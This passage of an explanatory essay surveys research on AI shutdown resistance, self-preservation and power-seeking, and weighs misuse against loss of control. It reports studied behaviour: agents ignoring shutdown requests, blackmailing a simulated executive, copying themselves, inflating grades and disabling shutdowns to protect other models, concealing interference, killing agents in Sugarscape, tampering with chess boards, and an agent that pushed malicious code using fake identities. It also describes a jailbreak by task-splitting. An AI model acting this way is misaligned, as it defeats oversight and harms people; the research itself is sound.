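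These results are strong evidence that unclear instructions caused most of the resistance in this test. They are also evidence against the idea that the models were imitating a human fear of death, since the threat of replacement made no difference. The models complied fully once the maths was finished. Instrumental reasoning would explain this, but so would trained persistence or unclear instructions, because no task was left to conflict with the shutdown order.

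Not everyone accepted that the original instructions were unclear. One commenter imagined a student taking a maths quiz who has been told to let anyone who asks take away the pen. It would be odd for the student to hide it. Another commenter thought the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along, but gave more weight to an explicit order than to the maths. In the coffee robot example, the clearer instruction corresponds to a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of the job.

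A reply in the same discussion distinguished a narrow form of self-preservation, which comes from the task in the prompt, from a general one that a model would bring to every task. It argued that the narrow form is much less dangerous because people can remove it by writing better instructions. The first side answered that if nearly every task gives a model the same reason to keep running, the model can rediscover that reason each time. They added that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. Both arguments are reasonable, but the disagreement is about future systems, and neither side claims that the maths test found a general wish to survive.

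A small replication supports the main result. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that used Palisade's code to test OpenAI's o4-mini. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With wording like Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, it never resisted in 100 runs. That result can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also seen no resistance in 500 runs of o4-mini.

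### Thorstad's reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers address it. He doubts that the maths test tells us whether an AI would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. He rightly points out that nothing in the test would have caused significant harm, and that it was a single study of a single task. Chin reports that Palisade also found some resistance in a robot in December 2025, which widens the evidence a little, but not to catastrophic cases.

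Thorstad also says that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, which some researchers already considered unusually risky. This is true of the runs in which the user's message told the model to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

His last reason is that Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the resistance disappear. But they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, not Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so their result doesn't show whether the same wording would have worked on it. With Palisade's strongest wording, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. That is a low rate for a maths quiz, but at the same rate, an agent that people interrupted 1,000 times a day would resist about 20 times a day.

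### When breaking the rule is the only way to finish

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on more ordinary office work, to reduce the chance that they would treat the test as a puzzle. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In two of the tasks, the shortcut was to interfere with controls that would shut down a machine or a training run.

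Across all seven tasks, models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving the forbidden shortcut as the only way to finish, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in matching runs where the procedure worked. This increase would be expected if the models were reasoning instrumentally, because the shortcut is more useful when there is no alternative, but also if training had made them persistent. Telling the models that success was critical, or that the stakes were existential, had no comparable effect, which counts against the idea that they were playing a role in a dramatic story. However, the figures combine resisting shutdown with other kinds of rule-breaking.

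### ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes another shutdown test. Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorems, is a co-author. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, added a request to shut down, and had a model choose what to do next.

The study used 50 recorded jobs from each of three collections: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2), and conversations between real developers and a coding agent (SWE-chat). Combining these 150 jobs with seven models, six reasons for stopping and ten points of interruption produced 63,000 tests.

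An agent that receives a message to stop has to consider whether the message is genuine. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave each request a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the signature. With this check available, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bugs, 3.6% of those on command-line jobs and 1.4% of those on developer conversations.

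The researchers had earlier run a smaller version of the first two tests, without signatures. They also hid shutdown requests in files and data that agents read during command-line jobs. An agent should ignore these, because anyone could have written them. The percentages below show how often each model failed to comply with a genuine request.

| Model | Bugs, with check | Bugs, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Developer conversations, with check | Hidden requests obeyed, out of 32 |
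|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

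Fable 5, an Anthropic model, failed to comply in 23% of command-line tests without the check and in none with it. It also obeyed only one of the 32 hidden requests. This looks more like caution about unsigned messages than self-preservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when the request was genuine, but a stranger could usually stop it too.

Unclear instructions would explain this pattern, if we count instructions whose source is unclear. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the signature's effect, because removing the signature also removed any mention of a trusted operator and the reminder that the agent could check. In 77% of the failures without the check, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for more time. Some of these agents may have distrusted the message, and others may have continued out of habit.

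Doubts about the source of the request can't explain every case. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Instrumental reasoning and trained persistence would each lead some agents to carry on anyway.

The reason given for stopping also mattered. With the check available, agents in all three settings complied most readily when the request said the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work. Instrumental reasoning predicts this, since finishing a cancelled job achieves nothing. When agents were fixing bugs, they most often failed to stop after a warning that they had used 95% of their computing budget. Kimi K3 responded to one such warning, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". It treated an order to stop as a deadline, which is consistent with either trained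 persistence or a misread instruction.

The effect of the interruption's timing varied by task. On bug tasks, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because more agents wrote that they had nearly finished. On command-line jobs, failures peaked at 4.5% in the middle and then fell to 1.9%. Qwen's failure rate on those jobs dropped from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

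### The reasons agents gave

Biyani and colleagues had another AI model sort the agents' explanations into categories. These are the main ones, as shares of the failures in each setting with the check available:

| Stated reason | Bugs | Command line | Developer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
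| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| No reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

Nearly a fifth of the failures in developer conversations may therefore have been agents that meant to comply and picked the wrong command.

The other reasons are poor evidence of motive. An agent's explanation is more text from the same network, and it may leave out what caused the behaviour. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the desperation that made Claude cheat didn't always show in its written reasoning. The sorting also had no category for wanting to survive, so an agent that said it was afraid to stop would probably have been counted under "other". And an agent that mentions its unfinished task might have calculated what it would lose, or might be repeating an excuse that busy workers often give.

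Biyani and colleagues point out two larger gaps in their tests. They tested only what agents do once a request arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. They also gave agents goals only through the assigned task. A model that had acquired its own goal in training might resist much harder to protect that goal, and these tests would probably miss that resistance.

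### Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

All these results would mean less if models behaved well only because they detected that they were being tested, which they often can. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took pairs of prompts from earlier research that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator, and found the pattern of internal activity that separated the two. In all six open models studied, this pattern also helped to distinguish standard test questions from real users' messages. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions gave no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which replies would give one. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

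It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models score as safer when they say they are in a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which the effect differed between models in size and direction. It also describes a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested made little difference to the answers of open reasoning models.

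Recognising a test could make a model either more or less likely to resist shutdown. Gemini sometimes resisted because it treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. A model that recognises a safety test may instead comply because that is the right answer. So we can't assume that models resist shutdown more often in real use than in tests.

Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each of their transcripts was to come from a test. The average was 95% for bugs and 97.5% for command-line jobs, but 79% for developer conversations. Transcripts of real use averaged 81%, so the developer conversations looked about as natural to the judges as real use. The four models that complied every time in those conversations evidently didn't need an obvious test to behave well. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the judges may miss clues that the tested models pick up.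 Forkast reports that, according to OpenAI, one of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, reasons aloud about being tested more than GPT-5.5 did.

Cases from real use would avoid this problem, but *The Law of Stop* notes that nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown outside tests. OpenAI has disclosed one relevant case, described in IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). An internal model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its running copy. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved its work to the new system.

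A model might prepare for shutdown as a means to its goals, or because it is imitating a conscientious employee. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the behaviour did not amount to misalignment, but that a model which thinks about shutdown and prepares for it could make other incidents more serious.

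## Do AI systems protect themselves, compete or seek power in other tests?

In a shutdown test, someone explicitly asks a model to stop. In other experiments, researchers put a model's survival, resources or standing at risk without asking it to stop, and watch what it does to protect them.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The best known of these is a study that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model played Alex, an AI that could read and send a company's email. Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was turning to a global strategy. As in Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail test, the emails revealed that the executive about to replace the AI was having an affair.

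Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* reports much lower rates for three other models: 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. The researchers adapted the test for these three models, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

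The researchers deliberately left Alex a choice between failure and harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes them as saying that getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial". They had to make the chief executive unreachable and have employees argue unsuccessfully against the change. The 96% rate therefore doesn't show how often real office agents would blackmail anyone. But not all the models were treating the scenario as fiction. When the researchers asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real, Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real.

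In a more extreme version, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most models were willing to cancel it when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

### The threat and the conflict of goals

Lynch and colleagues concluded that either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could lead to misconduct on its own. The result for threats is more surprising, because if Alex's successor will pursue the same goal, the work can continue without Alex. Bostrom made a similar exception for an agent whose copy can take over. An agent that resists anyway must have some other motive, or be imitating people who fear losing their place.

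*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a repeat of the experiment on seven smaller models. Three of them went through four versions of it, with 100 runs of each:

| Pressure on the model | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and conflict of goals | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Conflict of goals only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

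This is roughly what Russell's coffee robot would do, since it resists shutdown only when its job would otherwise go undone. But two pressures also make a more dramatic story than one, so the table doesn't rule out that the model was imitating stories. The pattern also didn't hold for a larger model, DeepSeek Chat. *From 8B to Frontier*, a sequel to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, reports that it blackmailed in 72% of runs under both pressures and in 24% when it faced only the threat.

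Two of the seven small models, Ministral and Gemma, nearly always noticed that they could use the affair. Ministral's written reasoning included this option in 99% of runs, but the model blackmailed in only 18%. When the researchers added instructions that all strategies were acceptable, the blackmail rate rose to 68%. In Anthropic's study, an instruction not to jeopardize human safety had cut one blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Neither instruction changed what the model stood to lose, so much of the difference between runs came from what the model treated as permitted.

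The sequel covered 22 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under any of the instructions tried. Without special instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. This gap between highly capable models is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-preservation simply grows with intelligence.

The low scores may make the models look safer than they are. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test in all 100 runs. Anthropic had also trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations much like this one. Kutasov and colleagues found that this model almost stopped blackmailing, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

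### Hinton's story about a chatbot that copied itself

Hinton's claim that chatbots want to survive as people do came from a story he told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. He said that researchers told a chatbot a different version would replace it, and then discovered that it had copied itself to another server.

Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. The researchers had told the chatbot that it must advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email explaining that the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal and would therefore shut the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself. Asked about this, Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4.

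The magazine goes slightly too far in concluding that a human told the chatbot to care about being shut down. The researchers told it to care about renewable energy, and it still had to connect its own replacement with that goal, though the email made the connection easy. The test gives some support to Hinton's argument that agents will adopt survival as a subgoal, but not to his comparison with the human wish to live.

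Few employers tell an agent that nothing matters except its goal. In 2026 Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues tested agents in four more realistic settings, where they had a chance to protect themselves, acquire resources or guard their goals. The agents almost never schemed. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview did, in 3% of runs in one setting. In those runs, it identified its own deletion as the cheapest option and gave the user false figures. Prompts designed to make agents more goal-directed could produce high rates of scheming, but wording taken from commercial agents rarely did.

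*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) reports a similar result from Google DeepMind's tests in real research code. Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. These results fit the coffee robot model, in which an agent protects itself when one goal outweighs everything else. They are reassuring only as long as developers don't build agents with goals that strong.

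### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation by looking for inconsistent decisions. Asking a model whether it wants to survive is of little use if it has been trained to answer no. They wrote 1,000 cases in which a company could replace its AI system with a challenger that had a slightly better average score. Each model judged every case twice, once as the incumbent and once as the challenger, with the same scores both times.

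The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommends itself both as the incumbent and as the challenger. Suppose the incumbent averages 80% and the challenger 82%. A model might argue that switching is too risky for such a small gain when it is the incumbent, but call the same two points a critical advantage when it is the challenger. That case counts towards the rate. A model that recommends keeping the incumbent in both roles may be overcautious, but it is consistent, so the case doesn't count.

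The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, so that is a useful comparison as well as zero. But random answers would also have a model voting against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare. Reversals were most common when the challenger was less than two points better, when models could use the downsides of switching as an excuse. They also continued when the incumbent was a known security risk, with the six models tested on this version scoring between 31% and 78%.

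More reasoning lowered the rate:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |

Migliarini and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model to separate the comparison of scores from the role it is playing. Alternatively, a model with time to reason may recognise a test of self-preservation and give the answer the researchers seem to want. When they told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33% to 20%. But its results varied by about 15 points between repeated runs, so the drop could be due to chance.

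A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model values survival. A lawyer who represents a landlord one day and a tenant the next would also score badly on a test like this, just by arguing for each client. Reasoning about the company's interests doesn't explain the reversals, because a better system would serve the company better.

Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the cases as outsiders. The challenger's answers mostly matched the outsider's, but in the models with the highest rates, the incumbent's often didn't. This is some evidence that the models weren't simply arguing for whichever side they were on, since we might expect that to distort their judgment in both roles. The extra resistance from incumbents looks more like self-preservation, although a model could have learned it from stories about workers whose employers want to replace them.

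The identity of the replacement also mattered. In trials with real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any model, including those with lower scores. Its 3.5% result may therefore reflect deference more than good judgment.

Researchers could separate a drive to survive from loyalty to an assigned role by having the model speak for a human employee or a piece of accounting software facing replacement. If the model defended them as stubbornly as it defended itself, a drive to survive would explain little of the result.

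### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. In some tasks, the model graded the other AI's work, and a failing grade meant that the other AI would be shut down. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, but all eight did so at least some of the time, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other AI's weights to a different server.

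*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its colleague deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another AI was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning mentioned that its own shutdown would leave the other AI without a partner.

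Hendrycks argued that selection could make AIs kind to each other and not to people, but *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, which describes a replication on five of the models, found no sign of such favouritism. The models did protect other AIs, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When four models graded a human employee who would lose their job over a low score, they were about as lenient with the human as they had been with an AI.

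This is still a problem for companies that use one model to check another. It also doesn't fit the coffee robot argument, because saving another model doesn't help a model finish its grading. Loyalty learned from humans would explain it better, and so would safety training that taught models to avoid harm too broadly. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause.

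Models sometimes also try to stop a model from being altered. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory whose staff planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The AI agent working there had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of those. Most of the 11 other models sometimes interfered openly, but only one interfered covertly, in a single run. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, so these rates don't show how often models would interfere in ordinary work.

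### Sharing and killing in Sugarscape

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a simple world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. Their agents moved around a grid, collected energy and died when it ran out. They could reproduce, give energy to others, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being told to.

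The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. Standing still uses one unit per step, so each agent could last about 20 steps. An agent that immediately killed the other could last roughly twice as long. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials.

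These percentages are imprecise because they apparently come from only six trials of each kind. All of them are multiples of one sixth, and 83% means five attacks. When the prompt also described the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials. If that description had no effect, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami see the results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" learned from human writing. That is hard to establish because their prompt explains how agents die and lists "attack and kill" among the available actions, so a model could easily take survival to be the goal. Their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive is also doubtful, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

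In another test, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisonous. It may have been protecting itself, or it may have judged that a dying agent couldn't bring back any treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, so any survival instinct they had was weaker than a one-line instruction.

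### Taking what the job requires

*Instrumental Choices*, the office-work benchmark in which models took a shortcut in 5.1% of runs, gives better evidence about power-seeking because some of its shortcuts involve resources. In one task, an agent has to stop a cloud service from running short of credits. It can either cut usage and ask for more credits or take them from another team without the finance department's approval. When the approved route was blocked, GLM-5.1 made the safe cuts, found that it was still 500 credits short, and took exactly that many from the other team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it, and left the job unfinished.

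Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also compared versions that permitted the shortcut. Agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task, so they don't seem to have wanted the resources for their own sake. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none.

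Competition can bring out similar behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially when told they couldn't win by normal play. This is ruthless, but the researchers had given them the task of winning.

*Lessons from a Chimp* also points out that researchers often use refusal to shut down as a measure of power-seeking. Treating the same refusals as evidence of self-preservation too counts them twice. If they are counted only as self-preservation, there is much less evidence of power-seeking in current models than of self-preservation. The remaining evidence is mostly from experiments in which agents broke a rule to get what a task required, and researchers saw no agent stockpile money or computing power for later use in these experiments.

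### How little of this concerns dominance

Blackmail comes closest to dominance, because Alex uses a threat to make a person give way. But Alex makes the threat to keep its job or pursue its goal, and the test ends after that. A single threat can't establish the lasting relationship that biologists call dominance.

To test for dominance, researchers could have the same two agents compete repeatedly for something both need, and then make it plentiful. An agent that had made threats only to get the resource would then have no reason to continue, so one that kept pushing its rival aside would be showing something much closer to an animal's drive for rank. Agents in Sugarscape compete and can attack each other, but an attack always kills, so no loser survives to give way the next time.

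## Is human misuse a greater danger than loss of control?

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argued against the idea that machines would have human drives, and called weapons, lost jobs, growing inequality and unforeseen side effects "more concerning than an inadvertent robot takeover". They cited an estimate that AI might eventually displace 47% of US jobs. Even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, they wrote, "the robots will remain under our command", and humans would have only themselves to blame.

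Misuse has to be deliberate, and of these dangers only weapons clearly involve it. A firm that replaces its clerks with software usually just wants to save money, and inequality can grow while every system works as intended. The jobs forecast is also uncertain. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes early signs that total employment may not fall, although demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining.

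Human command of AI does not guarantee safety. A world war could kill more people than most accidents with AI, even if every robot followed orders.

### Mistakes that people may be unable to correct

LeCun defended the ranking in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." He expected accidents but compared them to early jetliners losing their wings, a fault that engineers found and fixed.

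The main reason to rank loss of control above misuse is that people might be unable to fix the fault. Airlines can ground a jetliner after a crash, but an AI system that foresees a correction might prevent it, as Omohundro's chess robot would, and a sufficiently powerful one might do so permanently. After most kinds of misuse, people can still arrest the attacker and repair the damage.

LeCun also argued that people could attack the hardware a superintelligent machine depended on, and that a second machine built only to neutralize it would win if it had similar computing resources. These defences would help, but a rogue system might copy itself elsewhere before anyone attacked its hardware. The defending machine would also have to be ready in time and stay under control itself. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that armed defenders could have faulty goals too. LeCun replied that they would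 be like police with authority only over AI systems, but giving them that job doesn't ensure that they would keep to it.

Misuse can be irreversible too. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread, and a dictator with a completely loyal army might rule for a very long time. By contrast, some failures of control end as soon as someone turns off a server.

Bengio took a position between the two sides. He asked how anyone could guarantee, even if engineers could build safe AI, that nobody would "unleash dangerous AIs in the world" out of stupidity or greed for power. He added that the AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent for this to be a serious concern.

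His worry grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each group with a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group does so that year is about 1% with 10 groups and about 63% with 1,000. LeCun's claim that only very foolish people would leave out safeguards is therefore reassuring only if it holds for even the most careless group.

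### How to compare the two dangers

Which danger is greater depends on how likely each one is, how much harm it would do, whether people could recover, and when it might happen. Zador and LeCun's article mostly addresses likelihood.

Suppose there is a 10% chance over some period that misuse kills a million people, and a 1% chance that loss of control kills 100 million. Misuse is ten times likelier, but loss of control is a hundred times worse. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives an average of 100,000 deaths from misuse and a million from loss of control. These figures are only an illustration, and small changes to them can reverse the order:

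| Change to the example | Average deaths from misuse | Average deaths from loss of control | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Loss of control |
| The chance of losing control is 0.05% | 100,000 | 50,000 | Misuse |
| Loss of control kills 5 million people | 100,000 | 50,000 | Misuse |
| Misuse releases a virus that kills 20 million | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Misuse |
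| Fifteen groups could each cause a misuse disaster | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | Misuse |

How great a danger is depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be. Someone can therefore accept Zador and LeCun's claim that misuse is far more likely than loss of control, but still think loss of control is the greater danger because it would be worse by an even larger factor.

Reversibility matters because it affects how long the harm lasts. A disaster that people reverse after five years does a hundredth as much harm as one that is equally bad every year for 500 years. Severity can matter just as much. Bengio thought a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador, but if failure killed all 8 billion people, the remaining 0.1% chance would mean an expected 8 million deaths, not counting people who would otherwise have been born later.

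The chance of losing control is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose estimates of 0.01% and 10% seem equally credible. Their average is about 5%, which in the example means 5 million expected deaths, far more than misuse causes. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to treat the chance as zero. But the same arithmetic would rank any far-fetched scenario above a familiar danger if the scenario involved enough deaths. To avoid this, people who rank loss of control first need evidence that it is likely as well as severe.

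The greater danger isn't always the one to work on first. In the original example, a project that halved the risk of misuse would save 50,000 lives on average, while one that cut the risk of losing control by 1% would save 10,000. A smaller danger that has already arrived may also need attention sooner, unless preparing for the larger one takes many years.

### What official reports and surveys say

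*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest official assessment. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to a summary by IISD, a policy research institute, the report divides the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, so the report separates two kinds of danger that Zador and LeCun list together.

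The categories do not rank the risks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes some risks as already causing real harm and others as uncertain but potentially severe. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Evidence of past harm tends to make misuse look like the greater danger, because criminals can do a lot of damage with today's models, while a permanent takeover would need much more capable ones. That evidence is less useful for judging which danger will be greater later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing loss-of-control risk as a subject for research, which suggests that good estimates are still some way off.

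Surveys of experts don't settle which danger is greater either. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Large majorities thought that misuse deserved substantial or extreme concern. For example, 73% said this about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

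But the survey's respondents also estimated the chances of the worst outcomes. One group of researchers gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Differences in wording or between the groups evidently affected the answers greatly. The survey shows that many researchers took both dangers seriously, but its percentages are too unstable to use in the calculation above.

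### People who used AI to do harm

Misuse of AI agents is well documented. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

That November, the company described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The hackers got around the model's training by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was helping a security firm test its defences.

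In both cases, people supplied the motive and used the model for skilled work, so the AI did not need a wish to harm anyone or protect itself. These cases support Zador and LeCun's view that misuse is the more immediate problem, although the harm was far smaller than in the worst cases of misuse or loss of control.

### An attack that nobody ordered

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a different kind of attack. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models' hacking skills. An agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. To measure the most each model could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters.

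In 10 of the tests, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.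 The institute stopped all the tests within about an hour of discovering the attack, but the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier.

UK AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which would push it towards forbidden ones. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

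### Whether the attack needed a human-like drive

Mythos 5 had said that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access to test whether this mistake caused the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They started the replay just before the model submitted its code and changed the written summary that served as its memory of earlier work.

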